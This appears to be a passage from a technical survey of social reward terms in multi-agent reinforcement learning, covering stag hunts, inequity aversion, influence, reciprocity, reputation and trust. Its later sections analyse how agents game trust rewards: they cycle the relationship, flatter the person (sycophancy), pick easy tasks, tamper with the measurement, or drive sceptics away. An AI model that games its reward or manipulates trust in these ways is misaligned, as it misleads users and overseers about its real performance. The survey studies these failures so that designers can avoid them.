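A designer who wants a robot to earn a person's trust has to estimate that trust from the person's answers or behaviour. When the other party is also a program, the designer can often read its payoffs, actions and record directly from the simulation. Researchers who train groups of artificial agents have built relational reward terms from all three, mostly to help separately learning agents overcome social dilemmas.

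### The stag hunt and the partner's payoff

In a social dilemma, the agents do better if everyone cooperates than if nobody does, but each has a reason to defect. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, distinguish two such reasons: greed, the gain from exploiting cooperators, and fear, the loss from cooperating while others defect.

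In a common version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each get −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 0 and the other gets −3. In a single round, a player earns a higher reward by defecting, whatever the other does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

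In the stag hunt, players have a reason to defect out of fear but not out of greed. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. If both hunt stag, each gets a reward of 4. A hunter who hunts stag alone gets 0, and a hunter who hunts hare always gets 3. Both hunting stag is a Nash equilibrium, because a hunter who switches to hare drops from 4 to 3. Both hunting hare is also an equilibrium, because a hunter who switches to stag drops from 3 to 0. The hunters' problem is to reach the better equilibrium, in which both hunt stag.

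Suppose an agent expects its partner to hunt stag with probability p. If it cares only about its own payoff, stag is worth 4p and hare is worth 3, so it hunts stag when p is above 3/4 = 0.75. Now suppose the designer rewards it with the average of both payoffs:

| Agent | Partner | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| stag | stag | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| stag | hare | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
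| hare | stag | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| hare | hare | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Hunting stag is now worth 4p + 1.5(1 − p) = 1.5 + 2.5p, and hunting hare is worth 1.5p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 1.5p. The agent hunts stag when 4p > 1.5, or p > 0.375. If each agent thinks its partner has a 50% chance of hunting stag, the selfish agent hunts hare and the agent with the averaged reward hunts stag.

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, studied the general form of this reward:

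(1 − w) × own payoff + w × partner's payoff

With the payoffs above, the agent's threshold is 0.75 × (1 − w), which gives 0.75 for a selfish agent and 0.375 at w = 0.5. Learning agents confirm each other's expectations, so two that start above their thresholds grow more confident as each sees the other hunt stag, while two that start below settle on hares. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that, in every two-player game of this kind, raising either agent's w widens the range of starting beliefs that lead both agents to hunt stag. A designer who controls only one agent, and cares only about its payoff, can therefore still gain by making it care about its partner. Earlier researchers, including Babes and colleagues in 2008, had used potentials to steer learners towards better equilibria.

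In experiments with a stag hunt that gave a reward of 2 for joint hunting and 1 for foraging, making one agent prosocial helped a pair almost as much as making both prosocial. The result was less reliable in more complex games. In a gathering game, a young plant gave 1 point to whoever picked it, while a mature plant gave 2 points to both agents. One prosocial agent helped in this game because once one agent waited for the plant to mature, the other easily learned to wait too. But one prosocial agent helped little in a grid version of the stag hunt, where the stag chased the nearest agent. The chased agent usually ran into the stag alone before the pair had ever caught it together, so even a prosocial agent learned to stay away. In a five-player game where the lowest effort determined everyone's success, the group coordinated poorly even when all five agents were prosocial.

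A prosocial agent is also easy to exploit when the game contains greed. Averaging the two players' payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma gives −1 for mutual cooperation, −1.5 when one player defects and −2 for mutual defection, so the agent cooperates whatever its partner does. Against a partner who always defects, it actually receives −3 every round. A very high w can also lead an agent to make sacrifices that lower the total payoff. At w = 0.8, it would give up 3 points so that its partner could gain 1, since 0.8 × 1 is more than 0.2 × 3. Peysakhovich and Lerer recommend keeping w at or below 0.5, where an agent makes a sacrifice only if the total rises.

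Rewarding agents for one another's scores can raise the group's total and still leave an agent with nothing. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained five agents on their own reward plus a multiple of everyone else's. The agents played Cleanup, a game in which they collect apples worth 1 point each, but apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean a river. A multiple of 0.85 gave the highest group score, but Jaques and colleagues found no solution with a group score above 20 in which every agent scored more than zero. The agents learned to produce apples, but the reward gave them little incentive to make sure every agent got some.

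### Penalties for unequal payoffs

Hughes and colleagues made the distribution itself part of the reward. They adapted a formula that the economists Fehr and Schmidt had proposed in 1999 to explain why people in experiments often refuse unequal deals:

own reward − envy weight × average shortfall − guilt weight × average lead

An agent's average shortfall is how far the other agents are ahead of it, averaged over all of them, counting zero for any that are not ahead. Its average lead is how far it is ahead of the others, calculated the same way. Because rewards in these games arrive at different times, each agent compares running totals in which older rewards gradually count for less.

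The strongest results came from an envy weight of 5 and a guilt weight of 0.05. Suppose five agents have running totals of 10, 10, 6, 6 and 6. An agent with 6 has an average shortfall of (4 + 4 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 2, so its envy penalty is 5 × 2 = 10. An agent with 10 has an average lead of (0 + 4 + 4 + 4) / 4 = 3, so its guilt penalty is 0.05 × 3 = 0.15.

The two penalties worked in different games. In Cleanup, groups of five agents with the guilt penalty found solutions in which two of them regularly cleaned the river. The envy penalty did not help, since punishing a free-rider does not clean the river. It did help in Harvest, where apples grow back only if agents leave enough of them unpicked. Agents could give up 1 point to take 50 from another agent, and a single envious agent in a group of five penalized over-harvesters often enough to keep the apples growing back.

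Part of the benefit was that agents learned better about delayed consequences. The benefit disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed the extra reward. Two simpler games showed that the terms also changed the agents' aims. In one, an agent could press a button that sent its own uneaten apples to another agent. A selfish agent would never press it, but agents with the guilt penalty did. In the other, an agent could destroy a richer neighbour's apples without gaining any, and agents with the envy penalty did so.

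Both penalties had drawbacks in the main games. The fines in Harvest used up a huge amount of the group's reward. Guilt did not cause that loss in Cleanup, but it worked only when most of the group had it, because selfish agents could exploit the guilty ones.

The Prisoner's Dilemma helps explain the weakness. Exploiting a cooperator there gives a reward of 0 and a lead of 3, so a guilt weight above 1/3 makes exploitation worth less than the −1 from mutual cooperation. Mutual cooperation then becomes an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one because a lone cooperator still gets −3, and an envy penalty makes that outcome worse. Enough guilt turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a stag hunt, and envy makes cooperating riskier. A guilt weight of 0.05 is far too small to do this. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) reports that inequity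 aversion needs precise tuning and failed to produce cooperation in its Prisoner's Dilemma, with either the original payoffs or rescaled ones.

### Influence and reciprocity

Prosocial and inequity-averse agents need to see what others earn. Jaques and colleagues wanted a term that needs only the others' actions, so they rewarded each agent for changing what the others do. The reward is α × task reward + β × influence, where the influence of agent k is

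c = Σⱼ D[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, s) ‖ p(aⱼ | s) ]

p(aⱼ | aₖ, s) is the probability distribution over agent j's next action given the action k took, and p(aⱼ | s) is that distribution averaged over all the actions k could have taken. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

Suppose a partner heads for the orchard 90% of the time when the agent moves north and 10% of the time when the agent stays still. If the agent does each half the time, the partner heads there 50% of the time overall. Moving north then has an influence of 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. If the partner ignored the agent, the influence would be 0.

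In a test environment, one agent could open a box in which another was trapped or keep eating from an endless supply of apples. Ordinary agents opened the box in 0% of runs, while agents with the influence reward opened it in 88%. Releasing the other agent earned them this reward because it greatly changed what that agent did next. In Cleanup, one agent with the influence reward learned to move only when going after an apple, so other agents could tell from its movements when apples had appeared out of their view.

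The formula does not measure whether a change benefits the agent that makes it. The influence in the example is 0.37 whether the partner finds apples in the orchard or a trap. Jaques and colleagues acknowledged that an agent might gain influence uncooperatively. They expected less of this when influence passed only through messages, because a listener can ignore messages that don't help it. In their experiments, the agents most influenced by messages also earned more from the task (the correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest). They noted that this might depend on agents meeting repeatedly, so that a speaker that misleads its listeners loses its influence.

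Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, gave influence a direction. Their agents, called Reciprocators, estimate how much each action raises or lowers the other agent's expected return, compared with what its author would do on average. The Reciprocator keeps a running balance, which rises by the partner's effect on it and falls by its own effect on the partner. Its extra reward is

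previous balance × effect of the Reciprocator's action on the partner

If a partner's favours have built up a balance of 2, the Reciprocator gets a reward of 2 for an action that helps the partner by 1 and −2 for one that harms the partner by 1. If the balance is −3, harming the partner by 1 earns a reward of 3. The Reciprocator therefore aims to return favours and injuries, and a partner that learns from experience finds that doing favours increases its own reward.

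In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two ordinary learners averaged −1.98 each, which means they defected almost all the time. When a Reciprocator played an ordinary learner, the Reciprocator averaged −1.03 and the learner −1.06. A rival opponent-shaping method did better against an ordinary learner, averaging −0.65, but the learner averaged only −1.88. Against a Reciprocator, the same method had only a slight advantage, scoring −0.98 to the Reciprocator's −1.06. In a game of collecting coins, two Reciprocators scored about 8 per 32 steps, compared with about 2 reported for a version of LOLA that has to model its opponent.

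Reciprocators sometimes stop cooperating. The effect of an action is measured against the partner's usual behaviour, so a partner that always cooperates has no measurable effect and adds nothing to the balance. The extra reward then fades, the task reward dominates, and the Reciprocator starts to exploit its reliable partner. Once the partner retaliates, the balance changes again and cooperation returns. Zhou and colleagues saw this cycle repeat. They also chose the relative weight of the two rewards by hand, which they list as a limitation.

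### Moral rewards for language models

More recent work applies the same ideas to language-model agents. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) fine-tuned a model with reinforcement learning on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They wrote moral principles directly into the reward instead of collecting people's judgements of the model's answers.

The utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' payoffs. In this version of the game, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the opponent gets 0. The sums are 6, 2 and 4, so cooperating adds 2 whatever the opponent does. This reward is twice the prosocial reward with equal weights. The deontological reward instead enforces a rule by penalising the model when it defects against an opponent who has just cooperated. Defecting against an opponent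 who has just defected carries no penalty. A utilitarian agent therefore aims for the highest joint payoff even when its opponent exploits it, while a deontological agent only has to avoid defecting against an opponent who has just cooperated.

Fine-tuning with moral rewards got a model to unlearn a selfish strategy it had learned in earlier training. Some of the moral strategies carried over to several other games, also with two players and two actions. *MoralReason* (2025) argues that these games are too similar to the training game to show that the model had learned anything general.

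*Pedagogical Games* (2026) trained a language model only on numerical games, with no moral language, and then tested it in interactive environments with unrelated subject matter. Harmful actions fell by up to 35%, but only after training on repeated public goods games, in which a group shares the benefit of individual contributions, and only when the difficulty of the games suited the model's ability. Training on reciprocity between pairs did not carry over to the new environments. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma seems to be this kind of pairwise game, so it is doubtful that the 2025 results would have extended much beyond similar games.

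### Taking turns in an energy market

Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2026), in *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets*, studied software that schedules household appliances. In their smallest example, two households want to start a ten-hour job at the same time. If both do, demand pushes up the price and each pays $500, for a total of $1,000. If one waits ten hours, the price stays low and each pays $250 for electricity. The household that waits also bears $300 of inconvenience, so the total is $800. Neither household will wait, because doing so would raise its own cost from $500 to $550.

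The households could take turns over repeated days. Perera and colleagues simplified the problem to a game in which a clash costs each household 1. If only one household moves, it pays 1 + p and the one that keeps its preferred time pays 0. At p = 0.5, taking turns costs each household an average of (0 + 1.5) / 2 = 0.75 per day, 25% less than a clash. Turn-taking is an equilibrium as long as p is below the probability that the game continues for another day. Always insisting on the preferred time is also an equilibrium, so the households, like the hunters, have to find a way to reach the better one.

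The shaping term pays an agent for having made a sacrifice:

bonus = Ω × cost of cooperation / own bill

The cost of cooperation is the agent's bill minus what it would have paid if it had responded selfishly to the others' schedules. The agent receives the bonus only if its own costs and everyone else's are below their recent averages, so it gets no bonus for a sacrifice the others don't return. The agent needs to observe only prices and total demand, not its neighbours' preferences.

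In 1,000 simulated runs with p = 0.5 and a continuation probability of 0.51, most populations ended up insisting on their preferred times without the bonus but converged on turn-taking with it. The bonus changed which of the game's pure equilibria (those in which nobody randomises) the populations reached, but not the equilibria themselves.

Households that did not adopt the scheme also benefited. When only one side used it and the continuation probability was low, the other side saved more, because adopters were more willing to make the first sacrifice. Adopters still paid less than they would have if nobody had adopted, so they had reason to join even while others benefited without joining. These results come from simulations, and the detailed ones had only two agents with a few appliances.

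### Rewards based on reputation

Reciprocity works when the same agents keep meeting. In a larger population, an agent may never again meet the partner it helped, but a reputation lets third parties return the favour. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that a reputation mechanism alone was not enough to make learning agents cooperate, but that they did cooperate when it was combined with an extra reward.

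Raissouni, Bekhti and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation-Filtered Reward Reshaping*, give a full formula for such a reward. Each agent's reputation is

w₁ × average trust score + w₂ × competence

The trust score moves towards 1 when the agent cooperates with a neighbour and towards 0 when it doesn't. Competence is 1 divided by the agent's prediction error, the gap between the return it expected and what it then observed. An agent's reward is its task reward plus the average prediction error of its four most reputable neighbours, so it gains when those neighbours do better than they expected.

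In this formula, trust cannot exceed 1, but competence grows without limit as the prediction error shrinks. If both weights are 0.5, an agent that always cooperates and has an error of 0.5 gets a reputation of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5. One that never cooperates but predicts its own selfish returns with an error of 0.1 gets 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5. The selfish agent would rank far above the cooperative one unless the designer made w₂ very small. Raissouni and colleagues say that the weights depend on the task.

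In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents learned how to judge each other, and the judgements rescaled their rewards. The agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours on a grid, and cooperators formed clusters. Even when the payoff for exploiting a cooperator rose to 1.37, cooperators kept an average reputation of about 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

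The most recent work leaves the reward unchanged. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that treating reputation as a reward makes agents worse at adapting to new situations. Their agents use the environment's own rewards to learn how to assign reputations and how to act on them, and cooperation emerged when the agents trained together. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) also keeps the original reward. Its learner builds models of the other agents and calculates how its current action will affect the way they treat it later.

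### Trust as a control signal

*In Trust We Survive* (Chen, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reward unchanged and makes an agent's actions depend on trust. Its algorithm, Emergent Trust Learning, gives each agent a trust value between −1 and 1 that summarises how supportive or hostile the agent's recent experience has been. This differs from a person's attitude towards a robot. Good outcomes raise the value, harmful or unfair ones lower it, and a further term pulls it towards its long-run average.

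The agent's level of trust controls how it explores. At each step, the agent multiplies its exploration rate by 1.1, up to a limit, when trust fluctuates a lot, and by 0.995 when trust is steady. If trust is above 0.5 and the situation looks stable, the agent mostly repeats the cooperative actions that have worked. Otherwise it experiments or protects itself.

The hardest test was a tower with four floors and one agent on each. A platform started at the top with four units of food, just enough for each agent to take one. Each agent could take 0, 1 or 2 units before the platform descended. An agent's reward was the food it ate, or −1 if it starved, and the agents changed floors at random after every round. Agents with the trust mechanism succeeded more than 90% of the time, while two standard learning algorithms never cooperated stably.

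The success rate was high from the start of training and stayed flat, so favourable starting values may explain much of it. Chen, Barbero and colleagues partly addressed this doubt with a second test, in which they forced every agent to take two units for the first 200 episodes, bringing success close to zero. Once the agents could learn again, the success rate rose back above 90% after about 3,000 episodes. The algorithm also did best in a tournament of 500-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, where success meant averaging more than 2.5 points and mutual cooperation earns 3. The competitors in all these tests were simple, and the tower has few states, so the results are limited evidence about larger learning systems.

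A designer who leaves the reward unchanged must still decide which outcomes count as supportive or harmful in each environment, and how strongly each one affects trust. Errors in these decisions can make an agent explore badly or cooperate with the wrong partner, but unlike errors in a social reward term, they do not change the measure of success, which is still the agent's own task reward.

### Choosing and defending the weight

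With social reward terms, by contrast, the agent pursues a new objective, and the weight w sets how much task reward it will give up for the relation. As with the adviser's bonus for high trust, a small change in the weight can reverse the agent's behaviour. For example, in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs from −3 to 0, a prosocial agent facing a cooperator gets −1 for cooperating and −3w for defecting. Facing a defector, it gets −3(1 − w) for cooperating and −2 for defecting. In both cases the two rewards are equal at w = 1/3, so the agent always defects just below that weight and always cooperates just above it.

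The weight also means little without the units of reward. A weight of 0.5 expresses equal concern only if a point is worth the same to both agents. If a designer counts one household's costs in dollars and another's in cents, the same weight makes an agent count each dollar of the second household's costs a hundred times as heavily as a dollar of the first's.

Weights also don't transfer well between settings. In Harvest, the best influence weight that Jaques and colleagues found was 0.224 when agents influenced each other through actions and 4.825 when they did so through messages. In the simplified energy game, Perera and colleagues set Ω to 100, which made the bonus worth 49 at a continuation probability of 0.51, compared with a penalty of 1 for a clash. A bonus that large can steer a population, but the agents then optimize almost entirely for the bonus.

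Researchers usually search for the weight with the highest group return, which is another value judgement. Five agents with returns of 10, 10, 0, 0 and 0 have the same total as five agents with 4 each. On the equality index that Hughes and colleagues use, where 1 means perfectly equal, the first group scores 0.4 and the second scores 1. Jaques and colleagues also found runs of Harvest in which the group's return rose because one agent never learned to collect apples, which left one fewer agent to deplete them. They excluded those runs.

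Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, tried to avoid setting weights by hand. They used a small neural network to compute the social reward and adjusted it through a process modelled on natural selection. According to evolutionary theory, selecting each agent's social reward by that agent's own success would not produce altruism when partners meet at random. So in one of their solutions, all five players in a game shared the same reward network, and selection favoured networks whose groups earned the most in total. This found workable weights without a manual search, though the designer still had to choose the group's total as the basis for selection.

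Altmann and colleagues remove the adjustable weight. Their agents exchange messages about their rewards, and an agent that has done well at a neighbour's expense hands over the difference to that neighbour. If one player exploits another in the Prisoner's Dilemma for payoffs of 0 and −3, and the victim's recent average is also −3, the exchange moves 3 points, leaving the exploiter with −3 and the victim with 0. Cooperation is then the better choice whatever the partner does, and multiplying all the payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change that. The method relies on agents reporting their rewards truthfully. It also fixes the exchange rate, since the exploiter hands over the whole difference rather than half of it, and a designer who adopts the rule has to justify full compensation.

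## How agents game a reward for trust

Even after a designer has chosen a weight for trust, the agent may earn the reward by reward hacking, also called specification gaming. This means scoring well on the reward as written while failing to do what the designer wanted.

### Paying for progress

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

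Suppose the bonus were 1 per metre of approach and the goal were 1,000 metres away. Riding straight there earns 1,000. One lap of a circle with a 30-metre radius takes the bicycle about 60 metres closer and then back to where it started, earning 60. After 17 laps the agent has earned more than it would by arriving, and it can keep circling. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* traced known "bugs" in reward shaping to terms that are not potential-based. With a potential-based term, the agent loses roughly as much by retreating as it earned by approaching.

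A gain bonus for trust can fail in the same way. In version A of the adviser problem, steady service earns 1 per step, while a lapse and the repair that follows it both earn nothing. Now add a gain bonus of 3, paid whenever trust goes from low to high. Starting from high trust, an adviser who always serves never sees trust rise, so its return stays at 10. An adviser who alternates between lapsing and repairing collects the bonus at every second step:

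0 + 0.9 × 3 + 0 + 0.9³ × 3 + … = 2.7 / (1 − 0.81) = 14.2

This adviser's client gets no service. The two policies tie when the bonus b satisfies 0.9b / 0.19 = 10, which gives b ≈ 2.11. If b is higher, the adviser does best by damaging the relationship in order to repair it.

### Paying for high trust

The bonus can reward high trust instead of increases in trust. A level bonus of 3 fixes version A but fails in version B, where candour earns 4 and loses the client's trust. An adviser who always agrees now earns 1 + 3 at every step, for a return of 40. One who is candid whenever trust is high earns 4 for candour, with no bonus because that step ends in low trust, and then 3 for the repair, for a return of (4 + 0.9 × 3) / 0.19 = 35.3.

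| Version and policy | Task return | Return with gain bonus of 3 | Return with level bonus of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: always serve | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| A: lapse and repair | 0 | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| B: always agree | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| B: be candid and repair | 21.05 | 35.3 | 35.3 |

In version B, the adviser does best by always agreeing once the level bonus is above its threshold of 2.1, even though agreeing earns less than half the task return of candour. Each bonus is harmless in the version where the other one fails, so a designer can't pick the safe bonus without knowing what the trust-losing action is worth.

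### What counts as hacking

We can call these policies hacks only if we say what the designer wanted. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) assumes a true reward, which captures the designer's aim, and a proxy, from which the agent learns. The pair is hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return on the proxy and lowers it on the true reward. With the task reward as the true reward, both bonuses of 3 are hackable. Switching from service to lapse-and-repair raises the proxy return from 10 to 14.2 and lowers the true return from 10 to 0. Switching from candour to agreement raises the proxy return from 35.3 to 40 and lowers the true return from 21.05 to 10.

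Whether an adviser who always agrees has hacked the reward depends on that choice of true reward. A designer who values each step of high trust at 3 for its own sake should be content with this adviser. The agreement is hacking only if the designer wanted trust as a sign of good advice.

Unhackable proxies are rare. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, for an owner who values each room at 1. Rewarding only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. Rewarding the attic and the bedroom is not hackable if the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms, but it becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic and kitchen every day scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 2 to the owner. Cleaning the attic and bedroom on nine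 days out of ten, and nothing on the tenth, averages 1.8 on both, so it scores higher but is worth less to the owner.

The general argument also uses randomisation. Suppose the true reward and the proxy agree on the best policy and the worst one. An agent that chooses between these two by tossing a weighted coin at the start can reach any return in between on both scales. Suppose another policy lies 70% of the way from worst to best on the true reward but only 40% of the way on the proxy. Choosing the best policy 55% of the time, and the worst otherwise, scores higher than that policy on the proxy but lower on the true reward. This can be ruled out only if every policy lies the same fraction of the way from worst to best on both scales, which means the two rewards rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that can randomise only over single actions.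 Apart from identical rankings, the only exception is a reward that gives every policy the same return.

This result is severe for shaping because, if the task reward is the true reward, any shaping term that changes the ranking of even two policies makes the pair of rewards hackable. But *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* calls its definition "arguably too strict". The definition counts reversals between policies that training would never find, so a hackable reward may never be hacked. Unhackable pairs are also less restricted when the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, as the cleaning robot did before it could randomise.

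*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking that is closer to the way designers work. It starts from a base policy, which is an ordinary way of behaving, such as typical human driving. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward across the states and actions that occur under the base policy. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This definition excludes rewards that were never sensible and sets a threshold for how bad an outcome must be to count as hacking. In a traffic simulation, higher average speed correlated with shorter commutes under ordinary driving. Cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the on-ramps, which let highway traffic flow freely while everyone on the ramps waited.

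This definition distinguishes between the two bonuses in the adviser example. In version A, for any base policy that sometimes keeps the client's trust and sometimes loses it, a gain bonus above 2.11 makes the total reward *negatively* correlated with the task reward, because the largest rewards come at repair steps, which earn nothing for the task. A designer who checked old records would notice this. In version B, for the same kind of base policy, the total reward with a level bonus of 3 is positively correlated with the task reward, since repair steps rank lowest on both. The designer would see no problem in the records, but the adviser who maximises this total reward has a lower task return than any adviser who is sometimes candid.

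Reward hacking is easily confused with reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces the reward, such as a sensor or the memory that stores the score. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of hacking and note that the boundary is imprecise. An adviser that edits a client's questionnaire answers is tampering with the reward, but if it flatters the client into giving higher answers, it is gaming the reward without tampering.

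An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation. Suppose an adviser earns reward only for sound advice, but every client in training already holds sensible opinions, so sound advice always agrees with them. The adviser may learn to agree with clients, and keep agreeing with later ones who are wrong. The remedy is to change the training cases, because the reward already penalises that behaviour. Under the level bonus in version B, however, more varied training would only reinforce the adviser's habit of agreeing.

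### Four routes to a higher trust score

An agent can *cycle the relation*, as the bicycle agent did with distance and the lapsing adviser does with trust. Randløv and Alstrøm observed the distance case in training, but the trust case has only been derived. Whether cycling earns extra reward depends on the details of the bonus. Guo and colleagues' search robot earned the same bonus for every rise in trust, however small, and in the Beta model every correct recommendation raises trust a little, so a deliberate mistake would only have lost the robot a bonus.

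Cycling increases an agent's reward when the trust scale has a ceiling, as when a client has already given the top answer on a seven-point questionnaire. It can also do so when the bonus is proportional to the rise in trust. Suppose the Beta model's client starts at (2, 2), with a success weight of 1 and a failure weight of 2, and the agent receives a bonus equal to each rise in trust. An agent that never fails can collect at most 0.5, because trust starts at 0.5 and cannot exceed 1. An agent that alternates failures and successes collects slightly more than that after 32 tasks. Its later gains shrink, but their sum has no upper limit.

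In version B, the agent responds to a level bonus by *avoiding acts that lower trust*. A robot could do the same by withholding an unwelcome warning or hiding its own errors. Researchers have observed similar behavior, called sycophancy, in language models, which can learn to agree with the users who rate them. For a robot with an explicit trust term, the behavior has so far been derived only in theory. The delivery robot's denials show that the opportunity exists, but no agent in that study learned to use it.

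An agent can also *choose easy tasks to look reliable*. Suppose it succeeds at 95% of easy tasks, worth 1 each, and 60% of hard ones, worth 3 each. Hard tasks earn more on average, 1.8 against 0.95. But with the same Beta weights, long-run trust is 0.90 for an agent that accepts only easy tasks and 0.43 for one that accepts only hard ones. If the designer adds b × trust to the reward for each task, easy tasks earn more once b passes about 1.8. The client has no reason to feel misled, because the agent is reliable at every task it accepts.

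This calculation is the evidence that trust-seeking agents behave this way, though institutions behave similarly. Skalse and colleagues cite universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to appear more selective. The robot that cleared bottles before the wine glass also started with the easier objects, but clearing the glass earned the largest task reward, so the robot had a reason to move on to it.

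Finally, an agent can *change the person or the measurement* instead of its own conduct. Researchers have observed both. In a small simulation by Laidlaw and colleagues, a robot waters tomatoes, and its proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler where all the tomatoes appear watered. After training on that proxy, the robot earned a true reward of 2.35, compared with 5.86 for the base policy. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that positioned itself between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp, which exploited the learned reward. The robot that unbalanced a pendulum to make its partner take over acted on the person, in this case with real participants.

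The blocked on-ramps suggest another form of this route, in which an agent raises average trust by changing who is counted. For trust, this has so far been derived only in theory. For example, an adviser with eight clients at a trust of 0.9 and two at 0.2 has an average of 0.76. If it drives the two sceptics away, the average rises to 0.9 even though nobody's trust has changed.

### Why a relational measure is exposed

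An engineer who finds the robot in the sprinkler can inspect the tomatoes directly. With trust, the measuring instrument can't be separated from the job, because trust lies partly in a person whom the agent has to influence to be useful. Sound advice and flattery reach the client through the same conversation, so a designer can't block the flattery without also blocking the advice.

Computing trust from the agent's record stops the agent from raising its reward by influencing what the client believes. But the agent can still improve its record by refusing hard tasks, and the score depends on someone correctly recording which outcomes were failures.

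Trust also changes slowly, which weakens a common safeguard. Designers often penalise an agent for departing from a base policy, usually by comparing the actions the two would choose in the same situation. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this penalty in a simulation of insulin dosing, where the true reward was the patient's health and the proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy could keep every dose close to the base policy's and still leave the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range, because small reductions added up.

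Without a penalty, the true reward fell from the base policy's −72.6 to −599 (in thousands). The best penalty on differences in action left it at about −73, no better than the base policy. A penalty on differences in the states and actions the agent reached raised it to −47.6.

An adviser could similarly slant each reply too slightly for anyone to notice and, after months, have a client who no longer checks anything. The dosing result suggests comparing the clients themselves with those of an ordinary adviser, including how often they seek a second opinion. That comparison requires a measure of each relevant change in the client, and it would also penalise an agent for honestly earning unusually high trust.

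### How designers misjudge shaping terms

Research on self-driving cars suggests that designers may not foresee these problems when they write a reward formula. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They were confident that 13 used reward shaping, such as a bonus for staying near the centre of the lane or a penalty for changing lanes. In the eight of these that they studied most closely, none of the researchers explicitly separated the shaping terms from the true reward or discussed whether the terms preserved the best policy.

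Knox and colleagues then compared a parked car with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. Of nine reward functions that allowed the comparison, seven gave the crash a higher return. In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox gives a simple example in which four steps of progress at +1 each, followed by a crash at −1, add up to +3, while the parked car gets 0.

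Knox and colleagues also calculated how often a car could crash before each reward function scored leaving it parked above driving it. For all nine, that limit was at least as high as their rough estimate of the crash rate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17, though one of the nine was for a racing video game. A very large crash penalty can teach a poor driver never to move, but they point out that a designer can address this with a separate, temporary shaping term instead of understating how bad a crash is.

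Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning design rewards for a simple grid world. The agent had to avoid being hungry for as many steps as possible. It could eat only when it was not thirsty, and food and water were in different corners. Participants assigned one number to each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The learning algorithms could learn the task from a plain reward for not being hungry, yet 97% of participants shaped the reward. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) found a similar preference when people tuned a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft, with 10 of 11 participants choosing frequent rewards over sparse ones.

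In Booth and colleagues' study, 53% of participants submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least one layout. The usual cause was ranking the states by how good they seemed, which 83% did, without adding up the reward an agent could collect by staying in one of them. One participant gave +1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both, which made the best policy to stay at the water and drink forever.

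Drinking matters in this world only because it allows eating. Designers follow the same reasoning when they add a level bonus for trust, rewarding high trust because it is a good state to be in. The participants included advanced undergraduates and doctoral students, and they worked for an hour on a single problem, so the exact percentages may not apply to professional teams. The mistake is probably at least as common when the state being scored is someone's opinion.

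### Small weights and frequent revision

A practical reply is that these examples combine large bonuses with inattentive designers, and that designers could instead keep the bonus's weight small, watch the agent, and revise the formula when something goes wrong.

The adviser example partly supports the reply when weights are small. In version B, candour remains optimal with a level bonus below 2.1, but the client is still distrustful half the time, as without the bonus. The small weight is safe in this problem because it does not change the best policy.

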